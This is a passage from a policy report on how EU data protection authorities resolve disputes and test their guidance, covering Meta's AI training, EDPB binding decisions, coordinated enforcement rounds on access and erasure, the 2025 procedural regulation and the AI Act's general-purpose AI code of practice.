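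The first ruling came on 23 May, when the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction sought by a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia. In summary proceedings, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder method that would work as well. They also thought the balance favoured Meta, since the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. For sensitive data about third parties, they relied on the Court of Justice's search-engine judgment, *GC and Others*, as the Board later did in its July 2026 draft. The Cologne court read that judgment to mean that the prohibition on processing such data applies once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

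Four days later Hamburg's authority dropped its order, saying that a measure for Germany alone was the wrong way to settle a disagreement among European authorities. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the case was not urgent.

The opinion seems to have narrowed the dispute. In 2024 authorities were arguing about whether any company could train on public data under legitimate interests, and by May 2025 the argument was about whether Meta's safeguards were good enough. The opinion was not the only cause, since the tennis ruling had already removed much of the basis for the strictest position.

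The Board's draft on web scraping will not settle the question either, because it covers only data that a company collects from outside sources. Meta's use of posts from Facebook and Instagram therefore falls outside it, even though the draft would apply to a start-up that scraped the same posts from a public page.

The Board never ruled on Meta's plan. The Irish authority let Meta go ahead without issuing a draft decision, so the other authorities had no draft to object to.

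### How a dispute reaches the Board

The most recent dispute to reach the Board concerned the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. According to the EDPB's decision (2026), a person represented by noyb complained about VRT's cookie banner to the Austrian authority in August 2021. The Belgian authority led the case because VRT is based in Brussels.

The procedure starts with the lead authority's draft decision. In 2025 the Belgian authority proposed to dismiss the complaint without examining the banner. The complainant had been a trainee at noyb, and the authority believed that noyb had directed the complainant instead of acting on the complainant's instructions. It considered this an abuse of the right to complain. Earlier that year the Market Court, a Brussels appeal court, had found such an abuse in noyb's complaints about the newspaper publisher Mediahuis and annulled the authority's order against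 the publisher.

The other authorities concerned can then object. Austria's did, because Austrian courts had rejected the same argument about abuse. Belgium's data protection authority (Belgian DPA, 2026) explains that its own case law obliged it to refuse the objection, while Austrian case law prevented the Austrian authority from withdrawing it. The two authorities therefore could not have reached a compromise.

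The case therefore went to the Board, which first checks that an objection is "relevant and reasoned". An objection that merely expresses a different opinion fails this test. The Board then votes on the substance.

On 28 May 2026 the EDPB (2026) sided with Austria. The Court of Justice's test for abuse has an objective part (meeting a rule's formal conditions while defeating its purpose) and a subjective part (intending to gain an improper advantage). The Board found that the Belgian authority had shown neither.

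Normally the lead authority would then adopt its final decision, but here the Board told the Belgian authority to investigate and send the other authorities a new draft, to which they may object again. The Board notified the authorities of its ruling on 19 June, after translating it into German and Dutch, and on 9 July the Belgian authority formally agreed to examine the complaint. By then almost five years had passed, and no authority had decided whether the banner was lawful.

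The Belgian authority had also dismissed sixteen similar complaints in 2025, and nobody appealed. Those complaints apparently ended differently because no other authority could object.

Lawyers for companies dislike the ruling. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on EDPB ruling* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects activist groups to copy noyb's method of using software to find suspect banners and produce standard complaints in bulk, because an authority can now dismiss such complaints only if it proves abuse. This could strain small authorities. But a misleading banner misleads visitors no matter who complains, and the ruling doesn't oblige an authority to find in the complainant's favour.

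### The binding decisions so far

The Board has adopted ten binding decisions under Article 65. The Facebook and Instagram advertising decisions of December 2022 share one row in the table.

| Board's decision | Case and lead authority | Case began | Final national decision | What the Board changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Twitter, late report of a data breach (Ireland) | January 2019 | December 2020 | Told Ireland to raise the fine, which went from at most €275,000 to €450,000 |
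| July 2021 | WhatsApp, information for users and others (Ireland) | December 2018 | August 2021 | More breaches, and a fine of €225 million instead of at most €50 million |
| June 2022 | Accor, marketing emails (France) | Complaints from 2018 | August 2022 | Told France to raise the fine, which went from €100,000 to €600,000 |
| July 2022 | Instagram, children's data (Ireland) | September 2020 | September 2022 | Added the lack of a legal basis; fine of €405 million |
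| December 2022 | Facebook and Instagram, advertising (Ireland) | May 2018 | December 2022 | Rejected the contract with users as a legal basis; fines of €390 million |
| December 2022 | WhatsApp, improving the service (Ireland) | May 2018 | January 2023 | Rejected the same legal basis; fine of €5.5 million |
| April 2023 | Facebook, transfers to the United States (Ireland) | August 2020 | May 2023 | Required a fine where Ireland had proposed none; €1.2 billion |
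| August 2023 | TikTok, children's data (Ireland) | September 2021 | September 2023 | Added a finding of unfair design; fine of €345 million |
| May 2026 | VRT, cookie banner (Belgium) | August 2021 | None yet | Told Belgium to examine the complaint |

Most of the delay came before the cases reached the Board. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, the Board decided less than two months after Ireland referred it, but the whole case took 32 months. The advertising cases took more than four and a half years from the first complaints, which noyb filed on the day the GDPR took effect.

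Ireland was the lead authority in eight of the ten disputes, and in all ten the Board sided with the stricter position or the complainant. Authorities seldom object that a colleague's draft is too harsh, so disputes tend to make outcomes stricter. The procedure therefore protects well against a lenient lead authority but poorly against an excessive fine.

The Board has also adopted two urgent binding decisions. In July 2021 it rejected Hamburg's request for final measures against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, but asked the Irish authority to investigate. In October 2023 it granted a Norwegian request and told the Irish authority to stop Meta relying on contract or legitimate interests for behavioural advertising throughout the European Economic Area. Norway had banned the practice nationally three months earlier, so the decision extended its interpretation to the whole area.

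### WhatsApp's €225 million fine

In December 2018, the Irish authority began investigating, on its own initiative, whether WhatsApp properly explained what it did with personal data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. It also looked at the data of people who had never used WhatsApp. When a user uploads a phone's address book, WhatsApp receives the numbers of everyone in it. It turned the non-users' numbers into shortened codes and stored the codes.

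In December 2020 the Irish authority sent its counterparts a draft decision proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Eight of them objected, and after months of talks failed, the Irish authority referred the case to the Board in June 2021.

The Board disagreed with the Irish authority's draft on several points. It decided that the codes were still personal data, which made the failure to inform non-users more serious. It also added a finding of a breach of the general principle of transparency.

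The Board's rulings on the fine mattered most for later cases. The Irish authority had counted only the gravest of several related breaches when it set the amount. The Board ruled that all of them must count, as long as the total stays below the legal maximum, and that the whole Facebook group's turnover was relevant to the size of the fine. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to correct its notices from six months to three.

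The Irish authority adopted its final decision in August 2021 and fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed. Of this, €90 million was for the transparency breach the Board had added, €75 million for failing to inform non-users and €60 million for the remaining breaches.

WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the Board's decision was a step towards the Irish decision, that only the Irish decision was enforceable against WhatsApp, and that Irish judges could review it.

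On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in case C-97/23 P. It held that the Board had settled the disputed points for good and left the Irish authority no discretion over them, so the Board's decision directly affected WhatsApp. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which must now consider whether the Board was right.

The EDPB lists seven other actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok against its binding decisions that were still pending when it compiled its 2025 report. The ruling should help those companies get a hearing too, because they can now ask EU judges to review the Board's reasoning without first persuading a national court to refer a question. The disadvantage is that courts in Luxembourg and Dublin can be hearing cases over the same fine at the same time. The main benefit for anyone wanting to know whether shortened codes count as personal data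 is that an EU court can answer the question for every country at once.

### The Irish authority's challenge

In the three decisions of December 2022, the Board also told the Irish authority to open new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The complaints had raised the issue, but the Irish draft decisions had not examined it. The Irish authority complied with the rest of the decisions but sued the Board over these instructions, arguing that the Board could rule on a draft decision but could not direct a national authority's investigations.

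Project DISCO's *Data Protection Paternalism vs. Digital Autonomy*, an article on a technology trade association's blog, raised similar doubts, calling such instructions questionable.

On 29 January 2025 the General Court dismissed the Irish authority's three actions together (the first was case T-70/23). It reasoned that an authority may object because a draft leaves out part of a complaint, and that the Board must be able to remedy the omission if it upholds the objection. Otherwise a lead authority could keep a question from the other authorities by not investigating it. The court did not think this power threatened the Irish authority's independence, because the GDPR requires authorities to cooperate and to accept the Board's rulings.

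The judgment strengthened the Board's position for the VRT case, in which the Board again told a lead authority to investigate something that authority had left out. But the Board can use this power only once the lead authority issues a draft, so it would not have helped the authorities that disliked Meta's AI training. The process is also slow, since the Irish authority did not have to start on the sensitive-data question while the Board's instruction was worth contesting, and the court took two years to rule.

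Complainants have also gained something from these disputes. The person who made the Facebook complaint asked to see the Board's file, and the Board refused because its decision had not harmed the complainant. In July 2025 the General Court ruled that the right to see the file does not depend on harm. The Commission has appealed.

### Faulty design or growing consensus

Gentile and Lynskey (2022) argue in *Deficient by Design?* that the lenient authorities critics often blame for the GDPR's weak enforcement, above all the Irish one, are partly a symptom of four faults in the enforcement procedure. National and EU procedures combine in ways that leave it unclear which rules apply. The lead authority has too large a role, or too heavy a burden, compared with the others. The parties, including complainants, have weak procedural rights. Because countries enforce differently, people are not treated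 equally under the same law.

In 2025 authorities started 1,299 procedures under the system of lead authorities and completed 572 final decisions, and no dispute reached the EDPB for a binding ruling. The Board takes this as a sign of progress in building consensus. Even in years with more disputes, it did not regard disagreement as a failure. In a December 2021 statement, which Poland's authority, UODO, republished as *EDPB cooperation on the elaboration of guidelines* (2021), it said that members often begin with divergent views and have to reconcile them.

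The large cases are better evidence of consistency than the totals. Many of the 572 decisions probably concerned matters on which few authorities would disagree, such as a company ignoring a request to delete an account. But when the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China, none of the other authorities objected, though all were entitled to. Between 2021 and 2023, similar cases against large platforms regularly went to the Board for a ruling. The Irish authority had probably learned from those rulings, rather than from guidelines, what its counterparts would accept.

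The absence of disputes is still weak evidence of consistency in cases that never produce a draft decision. The total of 572 does not reflect the open disagreement among authorities over Meta's AI training. Objections also take staff time, so a small authority may let a doubtful draft pass.

Developments since 2022 have supported Gentile and Lynskey's argument to varying degrees. The VRT case clearly illustrates their point about procedure, because national courts gave two authorities opposite instructions, and the authorities could not have resolved the conflict by being more willing to cooperate. Meta's AI training supports their point about the lead authority. The courts have somewhat improved the parties' rights by letting WhatsApp challenge the Board and a complainant see the file.

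Unequal enforcement is the hardest kind of inconsistency to measure. In 2025 Slovakia's authority imposed 542 fines totalling about €469,000, Spain's imposed 324 totalling €45 million, and the Netherlands' imposed four totalling €1.2 million. These figures don't prove that the authorities interpret the GDPR differently, because some countries fine small breaches that others answer with a reprimand, and large companies are concentrated in a few countries. But a shop owner in Slovakia probably faces a different risk of a fine from one in the Netherlands who makes the same mistake.

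Authorities now agree quite well on questions the Board has settled, such as whose turnover counts towards a fine. They agree less on new questions and on matters that the GDPR leaves to national courts. Relying on one lead authority makes both kinds of disagreement harder to resolve.

Scholars also disagree about how much needs to change. For *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues asked ten scholars each to rewrite one provision of the GDPR, and Lisette Mustert rewrote the one on the Board's dispute resolution. The editors assume that the law is basically solid and needs only minor improvements, none of which may weaken people's rights. On that view, the dispute procedure is worth repairing. Gentile and Lynskey's diagnosis leaves more room for doubt, because a better procedure at the Board would do little for cases that never reach it.

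### The new procedural rules

The EU has chosen to repair the existing system through Regulation 2025/2518, which keeps the lead authority and the Board but, from 2 April 2027, changes the procedure for deciding cross-border cases.

A complaint will need the same information wherever someone files it, so an authority will no longer be able to reject one for lacking details that another country doesn't require. If a company has already fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object, the authorities will be able to close the case early. In other cases, the lead authority will have to send its counterparts an early summary of the main issues and let them comment. Companies will be able to respond to the preliminary findings before the authority drafts its decision, and complainants will also be able to give their views.

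The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months.

The early summary may improve consistency the most. In the WhatsApp case, the other authorities formally objected two years after the investigation began, when the Irish authority already had a long draft to defend. Under the new rules, they could have raised the question of non-users' phone numbers before anyone had written a conclusion about it.

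The deadlines address delay and, to some extent, silence. If someone complains about a company's AI training in 2027, the lead authority can no longer leave the complaint open for years, and the other authorities will be able to object to the draft it produces. But authorities have missed legal time limits before, and this one will have little effect unless complainants can get a court to enforce it. It also applies to individual cases, so a developer planning a dataset would still have to wait for someone else's case to finish. The new rules would not have prevented the conflict between Belgian and Austrian case law, although they might have brought it to the Board sooner.

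The Board adopted a plan in November 2025 for preparing the authorities, and is adding new documents to its website to explain the rules.

### Reporting inconsistent guidance

Cases reveal inconsistencies only after somebody has complained or an authority has investigated. On 24 June 2026 the Board added another way to find them, a web form for anyone who thinks that two national authorities interpret the GDPR differently or that one contradicts the Board. According to the EDPB's *Supporting GDPR consistency*, the Board will regularly compile the reports, and its members will discuss them and consider what to do.

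The form takes little effort and could be useful. Companies that operate in several countries know best where the rules conflict, and until now they had no obvious place to report it. If forty of them describe the same conflict over cookie consent, the Board will have better grounds for choosing its next guideline than a general complaint about fragmentation would give it.

But the Board will not answer individual reports, and EDPB's *Flag an inconsistency*, the page with the form, makes any action depend on available resources. The Board hasn't promised to publish the reports or to correct a conflict by a certain date. A national authority can also keep its guideline after the discussion, because the form gives the Board no new powers. The hotel chain can report that Ireland allows six months and Spain 24, but until one of them changes its guidance, the chain's safest course is to ask everyone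 again after six months.

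## Coordinated enforcement as a test of the guidance

Complaints and disputes mostly concern organisations that somebody already suspects. In the yearly coordinated enforcement action, the authorities also question organisations, usually by questionnaire, even if nobody has complained about them. This is the Board's only regular way to see whether its guidance has reached the people who have to apply it.

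### How a round works

The Board set up the Coordinated Enforcement Framework in October 2020 and ran the first round in 2022. Each autumn the heads of the authorities choose a topic for the following year. They picked the rights of access and erasure because people often use them and often complain about how organisations respond.

The authorities that join agree on a questionnaire in English and then translate it. Only some questions are compulsory. An authority can drop the others or add its own for a particular sector. It also chooses which organisations to contact and what legal form the exercise takes. In a fact-finding exercise, organisations can usually decline to answer, and the authority mainly wants to learn how they work. In a formal investigation, they have to answer, and the authority can issue an order or a fine at the end. Many authorities start with fact-finding and decide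 afterwards whether any answers justify an investigation.

Each authority submits a national report in September, and the Board combines these into a joint report early the next year. The joint report makes non-binding recommendations to organisations and suggestions to the authorities and the Board itself. An authority may then investigate particular organisations or publish advice, and the Board may write or revise guidance. For the erasure round, the Board chose the topic in October 2024 and adopted the joint report 16 months later.

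### The rounds so far

The last column counts authorities, since one authority may investigate several organisations. For 2022 and 2025 it includes authorities that continued investigations they had already opened.

| Year | Topic | Authorities taking part | Organisations covered | Authorities investigating formally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cloud services in the public sector | 22 | 98 public bodies contacted | 7 |
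| 2023 | Data protection officers | 26 at launch | More than 17,000 replies | Mostly questionnaires |
| 2024 | Right of access | 30 | 1,185 answered, of about 13,900 contacted | 11 |
| 2025 | Right to erasure | 32 | 764 answered, of 7,943 contacted | 9 |
| 2026 | Transparency | 25 | Under way | Under way |
| 2027 | Automated decisions in recruitment, including AI | Signing up | Not yet started | Not yet started |

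The first round showed that some problems have little to do with guidance. According to the EDPB's *2022 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2023), 87 of the 98 public bodies used cloud services or planned to by the end of that year, but only 32 of the 87 had carried out a data protection impact assessment. A clearer guideline might lead more of them to do so. But most of the eight problems in the report came from the relationship with the cloud provider. Several providers announced new subcontractors in a newsletter or on a website, and a public body that objected could often only cancel its contract. A town council may understand its duties and still be unable to make a multinational change its standard terms. The Board advised public bodies to negotiate together.

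The 2023 round was about data protection officers, who advise their organisations on the GDPR and deal with the data protection authority. The joint report listed the obstacles these officers face and recommended ways to strengthen their position. The round is hard to compare with the others because it covered officers' position and resources rather than how organisations handle requests from the public.

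In 2026 the authorities are looking at transparency, meaning how organisations tell people what they do with their data. Digital Watch's *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep* describes formal investigations and fact-finding, with a joint report to follow. The main transparency guidelines are a Working Party text from April 2018, so the round could show how well they have lasted after eight years.

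The Board chose the next topic on 10 November 2026, according to the CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*. Authorities will examine employers' use of software, including AI, to screen job applicants. They will focus on applicants' right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means and their right to find out about such decisions. The Board expected authorities to sign up in the following weeks and the action to start during 2027.

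### Seven problems with deleting data

People can ask an organisation to erase their data in six situations, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw their consent. The organisation can refuse on five grounds, such as a legal duty to keep the data or freedom of expression. It normally has a month to answer.

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that in the round on this right, nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations and 23 only gathered facts. Of those 23, 14 intended to decide on further action once they had seen the results. The nine authorities that investigated formally looked at between three and nine organisations each, or between 27 and 81 in total. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average and a few rated it high, but the same seven problems kept coming up.

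| Problem | What the authorities found | What the Board said regulators might add |
|---|---|---|
| No proper procedure | 17 authorities found procedures missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed | Templates, checklists and flowcharts |
| Too little training | Many staff had only a general yearly session, or none | Nothing new |
| Too little information for the public | 13 authorities saw this; some organisations explained the right only to people already asking for deletion | A standard request form |
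| Misuse of the exceptions | Over a dozen authorities saw difficulties; some organisations applied exceptions without looking at the individual case | Examples and criteria for refusing |
| Unclear retention periods | One organisation applied its longest period to all its data | Practical guidance on setting periods |
| Back-up copies | Half the authorities raised concerns; many organisations had no specific procedure | An explanation of "without undue delay" for back-ups |
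| Weak anonymisation | Some organisations only masked the data or replaced names with codes | More practical guidance |

Suppose a former member asks the gym company to delete everything it holds about them, and the company closes the member's app account but keeps the visit records. Several organisations in the round made much the same mistake, treating account closure as erasure. The law is clear enough on this point, and the company needed to train its staff or read existing advice.

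Erasing the former member's name from back-ups is harder. The company copies its systems every night in case of a ransomware attack, and the name is in every copy. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" but doesn't mention back-ups. Altering a back-up can damage it, and the Board accepts that altering one isn't always advisable. Some organisations waited for the next copy to overwrite the old one, others deleted data by hand, and a few replaced names with random characters. The company could also keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again whenever it restores a copy. Approaches varied partly because no authority at European level had said which were acceptable.

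This difference matters to a regulator deciding what to write next. Another guideline won't do much for an organisation that has not read the last one, but a page on back-ups might settle the question for thousands of firms. The report partly makes this distinction, since it addresses its recommendations on training only to organisations.

Questionnaires and investigations also gave different impressions of refusals. Organisations tended to refuse either hardly any requests or more than half. The Board says that extremely high refusal rates may indicate unreliable assessments, but the authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals generally justified. An organisation with a legal duty to keep most of its records will refuse most requests. Authorities carried out few formal investigations, but through them they could find out why an organisation had refused, which they couldn't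 learn from its refusal rate alone.

### Had anyone read the guidelines on access?

The 2024 round comes closest to a direct test of a guideline. On 28 March 2023, the Board finalised its guidelines on the right of access, which allows people to obtain a copy of their data and an explanation of its use. It launched the round eleven months later, and one of its stated aims was to raise awareness of the guidelines. In Ireland, for instance, the Data Protection Commission sent a questionnaire to 30 organisations to assess how well they knew and understood them (*DPC national report findings under the Coordinated Enforcement Framework for 2024*, 2025).

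The EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025) reports better results for compliance than for awareness of the guidelines. Twelve authorities rated organisations' compliance with the law as high or very high and seven as average, while ten could not give a rating because compliance varied too much or they had too few answers. Only nine rated awareness as high or very high, and ten rated it as average or low. The Czech and Hungarian translations of the guidelines were not ready when the questionnaire first went out, which may have lowered awareness.

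Organisations seem able to handle simple requests reasonably well using the GDPR alone. They had trouble with details that the law states only in general terms and the guidelines explain. Some demanded an identity document from everyone who made a request, though they may ask for more information only when they have reasonable doubts about who the person is. Some refused requests made by telephone. Others routinely asked people to narrow their requests, or answered with a link to their privacy policy. Many named only categories of recipients, such as "marketing partners", when they should normally name the companies.

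The authorities know the guidelines much better than the organisations do. Twenty-nine authorities often or very often rely on them in decisions or advice on access. A small hotel may therefore first learn of the guidelines when an authority uses them against it.

Some organisations said they had revised their procedures after the guidelines appeared, improving their reply templates and training staff. Others knew the guidelines but did not apply them. Awareness and compliance were both higher among organisations that received many requests, but this doesn't show that the guidelines improved compliance. An organisation with hundreds of requests a year has reason to hire specialists, who would read the guidelines but would probably have handled the requests properly without them.

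The round also uncovered questions that the guidelines had not settled, such as how long an organisation should keep the correspondence after answering a request. The GDPR sets no period, and retention periods ranged from 30 days to ten years in Malta and from three to 45 years in the Czech Republic.

### What the answers leave out

The questionnaires are good at finding common misunderstandings. When 17 authorities separately notice that organisations have no proper procedure, the problem is probably widespread, even if they asked slightly different questions of different people. The questionnaires are much less useful for measuring how widespread a problem is, or whether one country does better than another.

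The authorities choose their own samples, which can differ widely. In 2025 Denmark's authority wrote to online casinos, Estonia's and Greece's to retailers with loyalty schemes, and Austria's to public administration. One authority processed three answers and another processed 155. The samples also change from year to year, so the Danish results for 2025 cannot be compared with those for 2024, when the authority chose retailers.

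In both 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in ten of the organisations contacted replied, mainly because a few authorities wrote to hundreds or thousands and got very few replies. The EDPB suggests several reasons, including a lack of staff, fear of an investigation and having no procedure for recording requests. The results probably make compliance look better than it is, because organisations with no such procedure may be missing from them.

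The answers may also be wrong. In 2024 about 74% of organisations said they had received ten or fewer access requests in the previous year. This surprised many authorities, and some had received complaints or questions about organisations that reported such low numbers. The EDPB thinks organisations probably undercounted because they had no central record or didn't recognise requests. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to check the answers.

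The Board has also not repeated a round. The 2025 round found some of the same problems as the 2024 round, such as missing procedures and poor information for the public, but it concerned a different right and a different group of organisations. Its results therefore don't show whether organisations handled access requests better a year after the first report. The Board could find out with little extra work by sending the 2024 questionnaire again, since it already exists in 18 languages. Five authorities let organisations answer anonymously in 2024, so the Board couldn't track every respondent, but authorities in the other countries could question many of the same organisations again.

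### From a finding to new guidance

Most of the joint reports' suggestions for the Board's next steps are things it "could" or "may consider" doing, without a date. The table shows what guidance has followed on some of the main gaps, with time counted from each report's adoption.

| Report | Gap | Guidance since then | Time after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, January 2023 | Control over subcontractors | Opinion on processors and subcontractors, October 2024 | 21 months |
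| Cloud services, January 2023 | Demands from foreign governments | Article 48 guidelines: draft December 2024, final June 2025 | 23 and 29 months |
| Access, January 2025 | Recent court rulings missing from the guidelines | No revision among the guidelines announced by September 2026 | 20 months or more |
| Erasure, February 2026 | Anonymisation | Draft guidelines, July 2026 | 5 months |
| Erasure, February 2026 | Back-ups and retention periods | No guideline announced by September 2026 | 7 months or more |

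Not all of these texts resulted from the rounds. The Board wrote the opinion on subcontractors in response to a request under Article 64(2), and it was already working on anonymisation when the erasure round took place. That round supplied further evidence that organisations wanted help with anonymisation, and some examples of what they were getting wrong.

The access guidelines are the clearest case, because the authorities had examined that text and suggested specific changes. The Court of Justice had given four relevant judgments in the 14 months after the Board finalised it. In one, the Court held that people don't have to give a reason for an access request, yet some organisations were still refusing requests because they suspected another motive. The authorities described the updates they wanted as small. They also wanted a short clarification because organisations had confused asking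 someone to specify a request with presenting a large amount of data in layers. If the Board can't make changes of this size within a year and a half, organisations have little reason to expect much from the larger suggestions.

Other kinds of help arrived sooner. In January 2025 the Board published a digest of authorities' decisions on access, prepared by an outside expert during the round. National authorities can also act without waiting for the others. Finland's authority announced that it had added to its own guidance when the erasure report came out, and 17 authorities, along with some of the German ones, planned advice, training or events on erasure. Acting nationally is quicker, but it can bring back the differences between countries that common guidelines exist to prevent. The Board intends to draw on national templates and guidance for its own texts, which would be a sensible solution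 if it does so before the national versions diverge.

The findings of one round can also influence the topic of the next. Poor information for the public was one of the seven problems identified in the erasure round, and the Board chose transparency as the 2026 topic a few weeks after the national reports came in.

### Questionnaires and fines

"Enforcement" is a slightly misleading term here. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, 1,949 organisations responded, but the EDPB names no resulting fine in either joint report. The fines it does mention came earlier. Croatia's authority had fined a bank €146,667 for refusing a customer a copy of their data. Finland's had fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a court reduced this to €70,000. The Dutch authority had fined an organisation €6,000 for ignoring requests for removal. By comparison, Spain's authority imposed 324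 fines in 2025 alone.

This count is incomplete, because the national reports date from the September before publication and many investigations were still open. After the 2024 round, Slovenia's authority planned to investigate a healthcare centre, a bank and a law enforcement body. Public bodies also made up more than half of the organisations that answered in 2025, and some national authorities can't fine them. In a cloud-related case in December 2022, for example, the Finnish authority found that a library website in the Helsinki area had unlawfully sent information about users' searches to Google, but it could only reprimand those responsible and order them to erase the data.

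Even so, few organisations that filled in a questionnaire seem to have been penalised, and the authorities have a reasonable case for this. A formal investigation takes far more work than a questionnaire, so an authority with a small staff can either examine five organisations closely or ask a hundred how they work. The answers can then help it decide which five to examine. Organisations already keep quiet for fear of an investigation, and they would probably say less if every admission led to one. The Board's chair presents the framework mainly as a way for authorities to work together more efficiently and consistently, which doesn't depend on fines.

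Authorities' questions can also change behaviour by themselves. In the cloud round, many public bodies knew little about telemetry, the data that a provider collects on how people use its service. In most cases, they asked the provider for precise information only because the authorities were investigating. Prosecuting 98 public bodies would have taken far more resources.

The argument works best where organisations break the rules through ignorance. It is weaker where a company knowingly breaks them to save money, because a questionnaire with no consequences gives it no reason to change. If authorities never follow up on poor answers, honest respondents may also come to see the exercise as paperwork.

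The recruitment round will test the method harder than the erasure round did. An employer may sincerely report that a person makes every hiring decision, even though its recruiters open only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest out of 600. The employer may not know how the software ranks applications, and the supplier may refuse to explain. An authority that relies on the employer's form will record a human decision, but one that visits the office and watches a recruiter work may conclude that the software rejected 580 people.

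## How the EU AI Act uses guidelines and a code of practice

Software that ranks job applicants, already covered by the GDPR, will soon fall under the EU's AI Act as well. The Act classes it as high-risk, so the firm that sells it will have to manage its risks, keep records and make it accurate enough for its purpose. Someone then has to explain how accurate that is. Under the GDPR, the Board and the national authorities did this kind of work, mostly without deadlines. The AI Act's legislators divided it between several kinds of text and set deadlines for some of them. So many of the texts came late that in July 2026 the EU postponed part of the law.

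### Guidelines, codes and standards

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can do many tasks. Three kinds of text fill in the details.

| Text | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it |
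|---|---|---|
| Guideline (Article 96) | The Commission | Knowledge of how the Commission reads the Act |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | A way to show compliance, which the AI Office can still question |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | A legal presumption that it complies |

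The Commission's guidelines are the nearest equivalent to the Board's. They cover topics such as the definition of an AI system, the prohibited practices and the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission updates them when it thinks this is necessary, with no fixed schedule.

National authorities enforce the GDPR, but the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. OpenAI therefore can't get conflicting answers about those rules from regulators in Dublin and Hamburg. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, so a company that sells CV-screening software can often get different answers in different countries.

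Standards come from product safety law, which has long relied on them for goods such as toys and lifts. Experts, many from industry, agree on a technical text, which might describe how to test whether CV software makes more mistakes about women than about men. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

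The code of practice is a newer idea. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared. They needed something quicker to produce than a standard. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy suggested codes of conduct, and codes of practice appeared in the final text soon afterwards.

### Writing the code in under a year

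The legislators wanted the code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. Under Article 56, the Commission could write binding common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies had a good reason to take part, because they could expect less influence over rules the Commission wrote alone.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Its first consultation received 427 submissions, and almost 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The AI Office chose thirteen independent, unpaid experts, who led the working groups and wrote the text. Most of them came from computer science or AI governance, and only the two responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal.

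The code's drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collecting comments before each new version. The text changed a great deal, growing from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about eleven months after the AI Office's call. The Board took longer than that just to turn its blockchain draft into a final guideline.

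The experts who drafted the code could work quickly partly because they didn't need consensus and could adopt a measure that most participants disliked, whereas the Board's rapporteurs have to satisfy about thirty authorities. National AI authorities had no influence on the code because hardly any were operating yet.

Model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants met the experts in large online meetings where few people could speak. This gave the companies being regulated more access than their critics had, though it can be defended because developers know best how their models work and only they can sign the code. Outsiders can't easily find out how much difference the access made, because the experts signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. There was no formal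 vote on the text, so if a measure works badly, the experts, the AI Office and the companies can each say that the others shaped it.

### Three chapters

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* publishes the code as three separately written chapters. Two of them, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting the model, which the provider keeps ready for the AI Office and for firms that build products on the model. In the copyright chapter, providers commit to a policy for respecting copyright, including when their crawlers reach a website that has opted out of AI training.

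The chapter on safety and security is by far the longest, and it applies only to providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", a category that the Act ties mainly to the amount of computation used in training. A signatory writes a framework for assessing and reducing four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. It decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and sends the AI Office a report on each model it puts on the market. It also commits to reporting serious incidents.

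The model developer thus sets much of its own standard, much as the gym company does when it weighs its own interests against its members'. But the gym company only has to show its assessment to an authority that asks for it, whereas the AI Office routinely receives the developer's report and can compare it with those of competitors.

### Who signed, and when the code will change

Twenty-six companies signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. The Commission's page now lists 21, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer is on the list, and neither is Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

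The signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code coherently. The Board's expert subgroups do similar work for the GDPR, but their members are regulators, whereas most people in the taskforce work for companies that the AI Office may have to investigate.

The AI Office is due to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives separate from the European Data Protection Board, must also regularly monitor whether the code achieves its aims. Because it has scheduled reviews and regular company reports, the code is closer to planned adaptive regulation than the European Data Protection Board's guidelines are.

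### Does signing prove that a company complies?

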